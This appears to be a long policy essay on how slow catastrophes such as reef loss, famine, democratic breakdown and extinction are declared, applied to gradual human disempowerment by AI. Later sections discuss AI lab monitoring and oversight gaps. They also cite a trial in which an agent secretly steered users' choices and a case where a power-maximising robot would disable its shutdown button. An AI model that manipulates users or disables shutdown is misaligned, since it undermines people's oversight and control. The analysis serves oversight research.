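In October 2025, 160 scientists led by the University of Exeter announced in the second Global Tipping Points Report that warm-water reefs had reached their tipping point (e-mc2.gr, *Planet’s first catastrophic climate tipping point reached, report says*). They concluded that the reefs will not survive "at any meaningful scale" unless the world cools to 1.2 °C above pre-industrial levels, and eventually to 1 °C.

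Scientists in effect waited to announce that warm-water coral reefs had tipped until warming looked certain to pass even their highest estimate of the threshold. *Warm Water Coral Reef Chapter Q&A* (McField, Pearce-Kelly and Roman-Cuesta, 2025) puts that threshold between 1 °C and 1.5 °C, with a central estimate of 1.2 °C. Warming had already passed 1.2 °C when the first report came out in 2023, but its contributors did not announce that the reefs had tipped. McField and colleagues explain that by 2025 the world had lived through a year above 1.5 °C, and ocean heat had exposed more than 80% of reefs to temperatures that can cause bleaching, in which corals expel the algae they live on. They had also become much more confident that long-term warming would pass 1.5 °C within a decade.

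The estimated threshold had also fallen. Under the 2022 estimates, the loss of the reefs was possible but not yet likely at 1.35 °C of warming. *Assessment of warm-water coral reef tipping point thresholds* (2024) lowered the central estimate to 1.2 °C and the bottom of the range to 0.7 °C. So the announcement reflected new damage, a new forecast and a lower threshold, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

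Peter Mumby, a coral scientist at the University of Queensland, accepts that reefs are declining but points to emerging evidence that corals can adapt, so some reefs might remain viable even at 2 °C. He worries that people will give up on reefs they think are lost. The Australian Institute of Marine Science warned that the global figure does not show large regional differences, and that a narrow opportunity to act remains because temperatures have not yet stabilised. McField and colleagues don't think everything is lost either. They write that "It's a process" and want more money for conservation.

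Part of this dispute is about how well corals adapt, which further research could settle. The rest is about what "meaningful scale" means. Even if Mumby's reefs survived, the 160 scientists might still say that warm-water reefs had gone. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Warm-water coral reefs pass their point of no return* (2025), Pep Canadell, who directs the Global Carbon Project, sets aside the controversy over what counts as a tipping point and stresses that the damage grows every year. That is probably the right priority for a government setting emissions policy, but it doesn't help anyone date the loss.

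### The case against "tipping points"

*‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues, 2025) argues that the phrase "tipping point" does more harm than good. Researchers have applied it to ocean currents, electric cars, food waste and the breakdown of societies, which have little in common. Even when applied only to the climate, it suggests a precise point that may not exist. In at least one climate model, the AMOC sometimes collapses and sometimes survives under the same emissions. Chance shocks can have this effect in the simple model too, when h is close enough to the threshold.

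Kopp and colleagues worry most about people mistaking negotiated limits for natural thresholds. In interviews and surveys in 2017, this confusion was common even among participants in the climate talks. Someone who believes catastrophe begins at 1.5 °C may support dangerous emergency measures to stay at 1.49 °C, or despair at 1.51 °C. If the world passes 1.5 °C and nothing dramatic follows, people may also stop believing the next warning.

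Kopp and colleagues doubt that tipping points prompt action. Democracies tend to change policy after a visible crisis such as a flood or a heatwave, but most tipping points are hard to recognise while they are happening. The evidence on this is thin, and Kopp and colleagues present much of it as hypotheses for others to test. In one experiment they cite, people who read about tipping points and people who read about steady warming did not differ significantly in how controllable they thought climate change was, which suggests that the phrase has little effect either way.

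Defenders of the idea reply that irreversible changes need a different kind of government action from changes that can be corrected later. Manjana Milkoreit, a political scientist who worked on the 2025 report, argues in Scientific American's *Coral Die-Off Marks Earth’s First Climate ‘Tipping Point,’ Scientists Say* that institutions have so far focused on incremental responses to long-term trends. She thinks preventing tipping requires cutting emissions immediately and removing far more carbon from the air. She was discussing the report, not answering Kopp and colleagues, who also want faster cuts. But she is right that hysteresis makes delay more harmful.

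A tipping point may not give governments an obvious place to set a limit, because its threshold may be uncertain. Suppose, as a crude simplification, that the AMOC's threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 1.4 °C and 8 °C of warming. Each extra tenth of a degree in that range then adds about 1.5 percentage points to the chance of crossing it, and going from 1.5 °C to 2 °C adds nearly 8. The risk rises steadily even though the collapse itself might be sudden. Governments therefore have a reason to stop warming as early as they can, but no reason to think that any particular tenth of a degree is the last safe one.

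### What human influence lacks

Knutti and colleagues say a good target quantity should be closely related to what people want to achieve and easy to explain. People should be able to measure it accurately for both the present and the past, and should understand how their actions change it. Knutti and colleagues think global temperature largely meets these requirements, but they doubt that science can determine the right number.

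Thermometers have recorded global temperature for more than a century, but there has never been an agreed way to measure H(t), the 0-to-1 scale of human influence over society. Climate scientists also have a physical theory in which warming is roughly proportional to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted. A temperature limit therefore implies a total emissions budget, which governments can at least try to divide among themselves. Nobody knows how much influence a country loses when its ministries hand over another thousand decisions to AI, so nobody could divide a limit on lost influence among ministries or AI companies.

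Climate scientists mostly measure warming from a baseline of 1850–1900. People had started burning coal on a large scale earlier, but there are no global measurements from before about 1850. Moving the baseline is contentious because it changes how much of the warming each country is responsible for. Country A would face the same dispute with worse records. For example, a company that started selling agents in year 3 would have good reason to want a baseline of year 4, so that its earlier effects would not be counted.

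In 1992, governments agreed on an aim for climate policy without a numerical limit, and country A could start the same way. But it would need to set a limit sooner. Climate negotiators took 23 years, until the Paris Agreement, to agree on one. If country A took as long, the last officials who could run the state without AI would have been retired for five years by the time it had a limit.

### What still carries over

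The negotiated limit is the most useful part of the climate precedent. Country A can set a limit without finding a natural boundary, as the agency does when it stops after 200 transfers. Kopp and colleagues want governments to treat temperature targets as benchmarks for limiting cumulative harm, and country A could describe its limit the same way. If campaigners instead predicted a collapse on the day that AI made half of all government decisions, and no collapse came, people would take their next warning less seriously.

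The country should also agree on how to judge a breach before anyone has a stake in the answer, which governments failed to do in the Paris Agreement. One chaotic month after a software failure shouldn't count, just as one hot November doesn't breach the Paris limit. But a twenty-year average would come too late for a country with eighteen years to act. An average over two or three years might be a reasonable compromise, though it would produce more false alarms.

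Hysteresis seems plausible for delegation, since people who have stopped doing a job can't resume it as easily as they gave it up. Suppose an agency's staff stay competent until AI makes 60% of its decisions. Once they have lost that competence, taking back a tenth of the decisions might not restore it, and they might have to handle most of the work for several years to relearn it. Slower recovery from failures could provide a warning. Each time the benefits agent breaks down, the country could record how long the human staff take to return the service to normal. If similar failures took two days to fix in year 5 and three weeks in year 12, that would be a reason to investigate, though the cause might just be a larger caseload. But a sudden wave of retirements could push the agency past its threshold before the record showed any slowing.

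Agreeing on a limit does not make anyone keep to it. Knutti and colleagues judged that the 2 °C target had not produced the cuts it required, and Forster and colleagues report that greenhouse gas emissions over the decade to 2024 were the highest ever. Kopp and colleagues suggest a question that would improve any threshold, namely what each institution would do if, and only if, it knew the threshold was close. For country A's benefits agency, the answer could be to stop all new transfers and retrain staff until they can run the service for a month without the agent.

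## How famine, democratic breakdown and extinction are declared

A rule about what an agency must do near a threshold works only if somebody can tell when the threshold is near. Relief agencies, political scientists and conservationists already make such judgements about famine, democratic breakdown and extinction, all of which can build up slowly. Each field has a written procedure for making its declaration.

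### Three conditions for famine

Relief agencies and governments grade hunger with the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), which has five phases. The fifth is famine. FEWS NET (2024), an early-warning network set up by the US government, lists three conditions that an area must meet:

- at least 20% of people face an extreme lack of food;
- at least 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished;
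- at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition and disease.

At that death rate, a district of 100,000 people would lose 20 people a day and more than 7% of its population within a year. In the phase below, Emergency, between one and two people per 10,000 die each day and 15–30% of children are malnourished, according to USAID's *IPC Explainer Graphic* (2022). Analysts also classify single households. Better World Campaign's *IPC Famine Factsheet* (2025) explains that a starving household is in "Catastrophe" and that the term "Famine" applies only to areas. If 19,000 people in the district were starving, they would be in Catastrophe but the district would not be in Famine.

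FEWS NET and other organisations don't declare a famine until a Famine Review Committee has examined the evidence. The committee can also give a weaker verdict. In 2020 it reviewed Pibor County in South Sudan, where violence and flooding had cut off access to services. The committee gave some areas only a "Risk of Famine" statement and left others "unclassified" (IPC, 2020), though people in an unclassified area may be just as hungry as those in a classified one.

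Deaths are the slowest of the three signs to appear, and surveys add a further delay. Suppose the daily death rate in the district rises steadily from 0.5 to 3.5 per 10,000 over 90 days. The rate passes two on day 45, but a survey that asks families about the whole period won't find an average of two until day 90, by which time 1,800 people have died.

### Somalia before the declaration

The UN declared a famine in Somalia on 20 July 2011. Researchers later estimated that the emergency had killed 258,000 people between October 2010 and April 2012, about half of them children under five. According to ENN's *Mortality in Somalia during food insecurity and famine (2010-2012)*, deaths began to rise in late 2010, well before relief efforts.

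The famine probably killed roughly 40,000 to 80,000 people between the start of May 2011 and its declaration on 20 July, as well as everyone it had killed between the previous October and the end of April. Mongabay's *Suffering without witnesses* (2013) reports more than 30,000 deaths a month between May and August 2011, or about 80,000 from the start of May to 20 July. If that monthly figure includes people who would have died anyway, the famine caused about half of the deaths, because the 290,000 "baseline" deaths given in FSNAU's *Study suggests 258,000 Somalis died due to severe food insecurity and famine* average around 15,000 a month.

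The strict definition of famine was only partly to blame for the delay in aid. Philippe Lazzarini, the UN's top humanitarian official for Somalia, told UN News (2013) that warnings since the drought of 2010 "did not trigger sufficient early action". Insecurity and restrictions on relief agencies also kept aid out. But aid increased substantially only in September and October 2011, according to ReliefWeb's *Study suggests 258,000 Somalis died due to severe food insecurity*. Donors seem to have responded more to the word "famine" than to the earlier warnings.

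### Missing data and a disputed death rate

By November 2025, famine had been declared in the Palestinian territories and two regions of Sudan, according to Action Against Hunger's *What is famine*. Two more Sudanese regions had met the famine threshold. In May 2026, UN agencies were still warning of famine in Sudan and of restricted access for relief workers (World Food Programme's *Risk of Famine persists* (2026)).

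In October 2026, child malnutrition was above the famine threshold in two camps in South Darfur, and child deaths had reached emergency levels. The International Rescue Committee's *War and El Niño-driven drought deplete food stocks* nevertheless describes the official alert as a warning of a "growing risk of famine". Passing one threshold isn't enough for a declaration. The alert, IPC's *SUDAN* (2026), relied on surveys going back to January. An army can therefore delay a declaration by keeping surveyors out of a camp.

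Researchers also dispute the death-rate threshold. *Outdated mortality benchmarks risk missing early signs of famine* (2026) describes a paper in the *Lancet* by L. H. Lumey of Columbia University and colleagues, who object that the threshold was designed for rural Africa, not for "middle-income urban populations". The World Food Programme's chief economist, quoted in UN News' *What is famine?*, describes the test as a doubling of the usual death rate to more than two per 10,000. But in a city where good hospitals normally keep the rate at 0.1, deaths would have to rise twentyfold. A threshold relative to the local death rate would be fairer, though governments could then argue over what the normal rate was.

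Warnings of famine don't always come true. In November 2026 analysts reported that the risk among displaced people in Baidoa, Somalia, had receded. They had earlier found a risk of famine there only "in a plausible worst-case scenario" (IPC's *SOMALIA* (2026)), so the earlier warning wasn't really a mistake.

### Dating the end of a democracy

Democracies can also collapse without a death toll. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg, asks thousands of scholars and other experts to rate countries on matters such as press freedom and the fairness of elections. It combines the ratings into an electoral democracy index from 0 to 1. Maerz, Edgell and colleagues, in *Episodes of regime transformation*, turn these scores into dated episodes with a few rules:

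1. An episode of decline starts when the index falls by at least 0.01 in a year.
2. It counts only if the total fall reaches 0.10.
3. It ends if the index stops changing for five years, rises by 0.03 in one year, or rises by 0.10 over five years.

A democracy breaks down if it falls below a minimum standard and then abolishes multiparty elections, holds an election that isn't free and fair, or stays below the standard for five years.

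Hungary is the largest current case. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives 2009 as the last year before its decline. By 2025 Hungary had lost 0.451 on a related index that also covers courts and checks on the government, an average of 0.028 a year. If the electoral index had fallen steadily at that rate, the fall in 2010 would have satisfied the first rule. The total fall would have been 0.085 by 2012 and 0.113 by 2013, so analysts could have confirmed the episode with the 2013 data and dated it back to 2010. Nord and colleagues have classed Hungary as an electoral autocracy since 2018, meaning that it holds multiparty elections that are not free or fair enough. Five years in that class would confirm a breakdown even without a flawed election. Their scores do not cover Hungary's April 2026 election.

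Confirmation can take much longer than this. Croatia's decline dates from 2012, but the country first appeared on the list with the 2025 data. V-Dem recalculates its old scores every year, so revisions may explain some of the delay. Nord and colleagues accept late counts to avoid "false positives", and publish a watchlist of countries close to qualifying. Four of the ten countries newly identified in 2025 had been on the previous year's watchlist.

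The rules can also miss a large decline made of small steps, as in a sorites argument. A country whose index fell by 0.009 every year would lose 0.36 in forty years without starting an episode. An episode can end because a government has little democracy left to remove, as Nord and colleagues say of Russia and Türkiye.

Once a democracy's decline qualifies as an episode, it usually ends in breakdown. This happened in 65 of the 84 episodes between 1900 and 2019 with a known outcome. In another five, the country fell below the minimum standard but recovered before the breakdown was confirmed. These numbers exclude every decline smaller than 0.10, so they are little help in estimating how often a small decline becomes a large one.

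### Whether to trust the experts

Other datasets often disagree about when a democracy ended. Maerz and colleagues compared their 65 breakdowns with two widely used alternatives and found that one recorded a breakdown in 30 of those episodes and the other in 26. Countries near the threshold for democracy are especially hard to classify. Nord and colleagues count 87 democracies in the world, but say the true number could be between 74 and 95.

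The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng question the use of expert judgement. They argue that objective indicators, such as how often rulers lose elections, show little global decline in democracy over the past decade, and that experts may just have become more pessimistic. V-Dem's researchers reply that such indicators cover only part of what democracy means. Both sides have a point. Adding more experts doesn't remove a bias they all share, but an indicator based on who wins elections would show no problem in the imaginary country A, where a new party wins power in year 40 and can't change the pension rules.

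A third approach is to record events. The research group Democratic Erosion has a dataset that distinguishes events that often precede erosion, events that are part of it, and events that resist it. Other researchers can verify a recorded event more easily than an expert's score. But a decline with few notable events would leave little in the record.

### Extinct beyond reasonable doubt

Extinction seems easier to define, because a species is extinct when none of its members are left, but this is hard to confirm. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the Red List of threatened species, once allowed a species to be declared extinct after 50 years without a sighting, according to Discover's *How Do We Know When a Species Is Extinct?*. It adopted a stricter test in the 1990s, and its *Red List Guidelines* now require "no reasonable doubt that the last individual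 has died", after exhaustive surveys of all known or likely habitat at the right times of day and year.

Experts presumed the Cebu flowerpecker, a small bird from the Philippines, extinct because they assumed its island had no forest left, but people found it alive in 1992, 86 years after the last record. IUCN calls this kind of mistake the "Romeo error", after Romeo, who kills himself because he wrongly thinks Juliet is dead. The mistake can help cause the extinction it assumes, because governments and charities rarely spend money protecting a species they believe is extinct.

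Caution makes declarations very late. In October 2025 IUCN declared the slender-billed curlew extinct, 30 years after the last confirmed sighting (*Slender-billed curlew*). It also declared the Christmas Island shrew extinct, 40 years after it was last seen in 1985. World Economic Forum (2019) still listed the shrew as "possibly extinct", a tag IUCN uses for critically endangered species that have probably died out but might have a few survivors. The tag lets researchers count likely extinctions without ending protection.

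Current Conservation's *Understanding how experts classify species as extinct* complains that, unlike the other categories, Extinct has no quantitative framework. The definition indeed contains no number, but IUCN's guidelines recommend calculating the probability of extinction from threats, sightings and surveys. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a species is extinct, and that each survey would find any survivors 30% of the time. After n unsuccessful surveys, the probability of extinction is

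0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7ⁿ)

The probability that the species is extinct is about 86% after five surveys fail to find it, and passes 99% only after thirteen. With one survey every three years, the thirteenth comes 36 years after the first. The calculation assumes that each survey has an independent chance of finding the species. If every team searches the wrong forest, thirteen surveys may provide little more evidence than one.

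A species can be doomed long before its last member dies. Biologists call it functionally extinct when the survivors are too few to sustain a population or play their usual role in the ecosystem. IUCN has no separate category for functional extinction, but its guidelines allow modellers to set the extinction point above zero individuals. Queen conches, which are large sea snails, need a minimum density to reproduce, for example, so a scattered population could be failing while many of its members are still alive.

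"Extinct in the Wild" is closer to a loss of independence. IUCN (2024) does not count a population as wild if it would die out within ten years without intensive care, such as people providing most of its food. The animals may be healthy and numerous, much as the citizens of country A are comfortable but couldn't run the state without AI.

The Red List also grades species that are still alive, from Least Concern to Critically Endangered. Its test for population decline normally looks back ten years or three generations, whichever is longer, so a fish stock that collapsed before that period and has been stable since may not count as threatened under it. IUCN defends this on the grounds that the list measures the risk of extinction, not how much nature people have already lost. A moving baseline like this would be a serious flaw in a measure of accumulated loss.

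### Comparing the procedures

| | Famine | Democratic breakdown | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Review committee | Researchers applying fixed rules to expert scores | IUCN's assessors and reviewers |
| Example of delay | Over six months in Somalia | 13 years for Croatia's decline | 30 years for the curlew |
| Example of an alarm that didn't come true | Risk of famine in Baidoa | Five democracies that fell below the line and recovered | Cebu flowerpecker |
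| Main opening for pressure | Control of access to the hungry | Disputes over experts' scores | Money for protection |

Somalia's delay is counted from the first rise in deaths and the curlew's from the last sighting, so the two delays measure different things. Conservationists also have good reason to demand stronger proof than relief agencies do, because a late famine declaration can lead to thousands of deaths a week, whereas declaring a living bird species extinct may remove its protection.

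All three procedures use several indicators but combine them differently. An area must meet all three conditions to be classified as in famine, while a species counts as threatened if it meets any one of five criteria. V-Dem merges its ratings into an index. The choice of rule has a large effect on both detection and false alarms. Suppose three independent indicators each have an 80% chance of detecting a real emergency and a 10% chance of a false alarm. Requiring all three gives a 51% chance of detection and a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, while requiring any one gives a 99% chance of detection and a 27% chance of a false alarm.

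| Indicators needed | Real emergencies detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99% | 27% |
| Any two | 90% | 3% |
| All three | 51% | 0.1% |

Real indicators are correlated, because malnourished children are more likely to die, so the differences would usually be smaller. Still, requiring all three indicators makes sense mainly when a false alarm would do great harm, or when a weaker warning already triggers action.

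Each procedure has such warnings: the lower IPC phases, V-Dem's watchlist and the Red List's categories of threat. They help only if people act on them, and in Somalia too few did. IUCN's *Red List Guidelines* (2022) also caution that conservationists who wait until a species is Critically Endangered may have little time left.

Each also has a standing body that keeps the rules and applies them to every case. To keep assessments comparable over time, IUCN avoids changing its criteria. *Three decades of classifying threatened species* (Akcakaya, 2026) sets out when changes would be justified. A government can still attack a result it dislikes, but it can't easily invent a new test for one country or one species.

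The final famine test requires a death count, which gradual disempowerment may never produce. Declaring extinction doesn't require a death rate, but it relies on a natural end point of zero and on people outside the species who can look for survivors. V-Dem comes closest to what a slow AI risk would need, because it can record the loss of political freedom in a rich and peaceful country. But it depends on experts who can still speak freely and judge independently. Nord and colleagues report that freedom of academic and cultural expression declined in 41 countries over the past decade. If every country handed decisions to AI at the same time, and the experts consulted the same AI systems before scoring the countries, nobody could judge the change from outside.

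## Measuring human influence and setting a trigger

To apply any of the tests for a slow catastrophe, the imaginary country A would have to measure how much influence people have now and whether they could take back the work they have handed over. Researchers have proposed many indicators of current influence. It is harder to tell from statistics whether people could take the work back, and the country may have to find out by trying.

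### Indicators for the economy, culture and the state

Kulveit and colleagues list possible indicators for each of the three systems in their argument. The table gives the main ones and a way each could mislead.

| Indicator | What it captures | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of national income | How far the economy still needs people's work | It can fall while voters keep full control |
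| Share of major company decisions made mainly by AI | Who steers firms | Managers may sign whatever AI recommends |
| Share of popular content made by people | Who produces culture | AI may choose which human work anyone sees |
| Number and depth of people's relationships with AI | AI's opportunities to shape beliefs | A companion may leave a person's views alone |
| Complexity of legislation | Whether citizens can follow the law | Tax law was complicated before AI, and AI might simplify it |
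| Success of democratic methods in changing outcomes | Political influence itself | Parties may promise only what they can deliver |

In the United States, workers' share of national income has stayed at around 60% for over a century. Suppose a country taxes its AI companies heavily and pays every citizen a dividend. Labour's share could fall to 20% while voters still control the tax and the pension rules. The fall would show that people had lost bargaining power, which might be an early warning, but they would not yet have lost influence. The share could also stay at 60% while employees spent their days following an AI system's instructions. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want statisticians to measure AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital.

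Cultural indicators are harder to interpret because, as *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues, people judge a culture with preferences that the culture has shaped. Counting how many of the most popular songs were made by AI avoids asking people how they feel, but somebody must still decide how many are too many.

People's success in changing outcomes comes closest to what country A wants to measure. The country could list every policy change a winning party promised and record how many took effect within two years. But parties would probably learn which promises were hopeless and stop making them, so the success rate could rise as people's influence fell.

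A public website, *Tracking AI Influence*, already gathers indicators for the economy, culture and society. Kulveit and colleagues do not specify what level of any indicator would be critical.

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) looks at who can settle a decision. A group is decisive if its members can settle a choice by agreeing, and minimal if losing any one member would end that power. Suppose a five-member board decides by majority, so any three members form a minimal decisive group. If AI agents take two seats, the three people can still outvote them. If agents take a third seat, they can settle every decision without a human vote, and the two remaining people can settle none without an agent's vote. That third seat lowers the human share only from 60% to 40%, but it shifts control of the board from people to agents.

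This gives a much clearer threshold than labour's share. However, a board of five people who choose between two options that an AI system picked for them would still look fully human. Moon and Boudreaux treat this control of the agenda as a separate way for people to lose influence, so an assessor would also have to record who writes the options.

### Power in bits

Some researchers have tried to define power precisely enough to calculate it. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined a quantity called empowerment:

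E = max I(A; S′)

A is a person's action, S′ is the resulting state of the world, and I is the mutual information between them, which is how much an observer could learn about the action by seeing the result. Empowerment is the maximum of I over all the ways the person could choose her actions. Someone who can bring about any one of k different results with certainty has log₂ k bits of empowerment, so two results give one bit and eight give three.

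Suppose she can instead choose between two coin tosses, with four different possible results between them. The result still reveals which coin she chose, so her empowerment is one bit, even though she can't guarantee any particular result.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure how reliably a person could reach each of many possible goals:

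W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ, summed over all goals g

V(g) is the probability that a person reaches goal g when she pursues it. The suggested value of ζ is 2, which gives extra weight to reliable options. A choice between two certain results is worth log₂(1² + 1²) = 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, with four different possible results, is worth log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits. If a pensioner could once get any of 8 arrangements for certain, she had 3 bits of power. If AI agents now offer her 16 arrangements but each request succeeds only half the time, she has log₂(16 × 0.5²) = 2 bits, so she has less power despite having twice as many options.

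They combine everyone's power at one time into a score:

U = −(Σ 2^(−ξW))^η, summed over all people

A larger ξ protects people with little power more, and a larger η favours keeping power steady over time. The experiment used ξ = 1 and η = 1.1. With these values, two people with one bit of power each give a score of −1. If one loses her last bit, and so her last choice, while the other rises to ten bits, average power rises from one bit to five, but the score falls slightly, to about −1.001. No gain for the second person, however large, would bring the score back to −1.

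Long-term power is the expected value of these scores over time:

E[U₀ + γU₁ + γ²U₂ + …]

The discount factor γ is less than 1, so later losses count for less. If each step is a year, a loss forty years away has 67% of its full weight when γ is 0.99, but only 1.5% when γ is 0.9. The choice of γ could therefore determine whether the loss from a slow-onset risk matters at all.

Heitzig and Potham tested the formulas in a small simulated grid with one robot and one person stuck behind a locked door. In all five training runs the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go.

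Measuring human influence across a whole society is much harder. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives revised formulas from axioms and lists the obstacles. The calculation requires a model of how the world changes, a list of possible goals, and a model of how people behave when they pursue each goal. It can be done exactly only for small worlds, and a country described by just 30 yes-or-no facts would have more than a billion possible states. The paper also warns that convenient but inaccurate models could produce wishful thinking, and that it may be unclear who counts as human. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* points out that humanity also has no single authority or agreed set of goals.

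Another problem is that the metric measures each person's power individually. One voter among ten million can hardly ever change a policy, so her power over policy is close to zero even in a healthy democracy. Heitzig and Potham suggest that one could calculate the power of groups as well. A person's score also includes whatever she can achieve with AI's help, so the citizens of country A might score highly in year 40 if their agents were reliable. In most of the cases that Heitzig and Potham analysed, a robot that maximised the score would disable a button that could destroy it, because people would permanently lose the robot's help if the button were pressed. They suggest assuming a small chance that the AI system starts behaving randomly or even works against people's power, which would lower the score of a population that could not manage without the system.

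### How much people delegate, and how often they check

The most detailed figures on delegation come from AI companies' own research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee its actions, and how the company divides its computing power. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, bring together the published numbers:

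- By August 2026, Anthropic's AI system, Claude, led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that it did most of a task from a general request while people supervised. It did none of the measured work fully autonomously.
- Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase.
- In November, OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every human workday.
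- Anthropic's automatic monitors flagged about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and people reviewed about 50 of them. That is one transcript in every one to two million on the company's most-used internal platform.

The last figure covers dedicated safety review, and staff also see agents' work while doing their own jobs. People still set the overall direction of research and make the most important decisions, such as whether to release a model.

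None of these figures measures how often people reverse an agent's decision. The nearest figure is for automatic blocking. Another Anthropic monitor, which checks actions before agents carry them out, blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion agent decisions that the company analysed for August, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). That could mean the agents rarely did anything dangerous or that the monitor missed most of the dangerous actions. Claude also rated how automated each kind of research task was, so the 26% figure depends partly on judgements delegated to Claude.

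Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers outside customers. In a sample of nearly a million actions by AI agents, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Almost half of the actions were in software engineering, and Claude classified them here too. The 0.8% figure offers limited reassurance, because a benefits agency might be able to reverse every refusal and still be unable to work without the agent.

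In the same research, oversight appears to weaken with users' experience when measured by approvals, but to strengthen when measured by interruptions. New users of Anthropic's coding agent let it run without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

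Another weakness of counting the volume of AI work is that the ratio of AI output to human capacity will look extreme whether or not people are in charge. For example, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to settle a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person would need roughly 3,500–4,500 years to read the output.

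### Testing whether people can take the work back

A low rate of overruling AI could mean that the AI is good or that nobody is checking it carefully. Pistillo and colleagues propose telling these apart by planting flawed proposals and counting how many of them people reject. Country A could do this with false tax returns. American airport security already does something similar by projecting fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray images. In 86% of cases in one trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been told to favour, though some would presumably have chosen it anyway.

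*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke and Rosenbacke, 2026) argues that an organisation controls a system only if somebody there can spot serious trouble, contest a decision, halt the system and undo what it did. That person must also stand to lose something by failing to act. The paper calls for organisations to publish how long they take to build a system and how long they take to check it. Speed matters because agents keep working while people investigate. In one OpenAI incident, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing it three minutes later, but the run went on for another two and a half hours. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people reviewed only 50 a week, they would need almost two years to clear them.

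The most direct test is to run a service without AI. Country A could choose a benefits office at random, switch off its agents for a month, and compare the office's errors and delays with the usual figures. The test would have to come with little warning, or managers would borrow staff from elsewhere. Some people's payments would be late, so the country should keep emergency money ready and be willing to end the test early.

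One office passing the test would not show that the whole system could recover. Suppose there are 100 offices that each need 50 trained people, and a national reserve of 500 such people. Any office could pass by drawing on the reserve, but only ten could do so at the same time. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations measure whether they could restore human decision-making and keep the necessary expertise. For country A, that means testing several offices together and counting the reserve only once.

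Delegated authority with an expiry date ends unless someone renews it. If an AI agent's authority to decide benefit claims lapsed after three years, parliament would have to renew it for the agent to continue. But if no staff could take over, members would renew it every time to keep the payments going. It would be better to allow renewal only if the benefits agency had recently run without the agent.

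Country A could also require every agency to be able to replace its AI supplier within, say, 90 days. Sienicki and Sienicki list replacement options among the things that can keep delegation from becoming disempowerment. The requirement would protect people from one company's prices or bad behaviour, but an agency that could switch between five suppliers might still be unable to work without AI, so it should have to pass tests of both abilities.

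### Twenty indicators and their false alarms

Suppose country A tracks 20 indicators, and each gives a false alarm in 5% of years. If the indicators are independent, at least one will give a false alarm in about 64% of years (1 − 0.95²⁰). Requiring several alarms reduces false triggers but also makes the country miss more real declines. In the table, each indicator is assumed to have a 15% chance of giving an alarm in any year early in a real decline, and a 30% chance later.

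| Alarms required | False alarm in a normal year | Detection in a year early in a decline | Detection in a later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 96% | Over 99% |
| 2 | 26% | 82% | 99% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 60% | 96% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 17% | 76% |

A rule that requires three alarms would still produce about three false ones in forty normal years. Requiring five would nearly eliminate false alarms, but usually a decline would be missed in its early years, when the country still had the staff to reverse it.

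Indicators will probably move together. A recession could change wages, hiring and company decisions at the same time, and if one AI model rates several indicators, an update to that model could shift them all. Suppose the 20 indicators form four groups of five, and all five in a group always agree. A single group is then enough to trigger a rule that requires three alarms. The rule's false-alarm rate rises from 7.5% to about 19%, and its chance of detecting an early decline in a given year falls from 60% to 48%.

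The country could instead count groups of indicators. Requiring two of the four groups would reduce false alarms to 1.4% of years but detect an early decline in only 11%. A twenty-first indicator might help if it measured something new, but not if it belonged to an existing group.

### A number, a panel or stages

With a fixed numerical trigger, everyone knows the rule in advance, and a minister can't put off a decision by asking for another meeting. That matters because, as *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* argues, visible emergencies repeatedly draw governments' attention away from slow losses. But a fixed trigger can't be adjusted for circumstances its designers did not foresee, such as a citizens' dividend that makes a falling labour share harmless.

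A panel of experts could allow for it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts usually answer questions, see how the others answered, and answer again. Its 272 experts considered many risks, including the loss of human agency. One thought the only chance to avoid the worst outcomes might be in the next five years. Such a study can show where experts agree, but it doesn't oblige anyone to act, and a panel may hesitate for years over a loss with no obvious date.

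Graded stages allow the response to grow with the evidence, as with famine warnings. Country A might use these:

1. If one group of indicators gives an alarm, the country tests several offices without AI.
2. If two groups do, or if the offices fail the test, agencies stop handing over new work.
3. If the offices fail again after a year of retraining, agencies start returning work to people and keep some of it there permanently.

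The first stage can be sensitive because a false alarm leads only to a test. If a test costs 1 unit and a temporary stop costs 20, false alarms would cost about 0.19 units a year at the first stage and 0.28 at the second. Stopping new transfers after every first-stage alarm would cost 3.7 units a year. The two stages together would also catch more real declines than the second-stage indicators alone, since a failed test is enough to stop new transfers. The country should also run some tests on fixed dates, in case the indicators miss a decline.

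A panel would still be useful for interpreting unusual cases. It seems best for each stage of the safeguard to begin automatically unless the panel publishes its reasons for cancelling it.

### Gaming and capture

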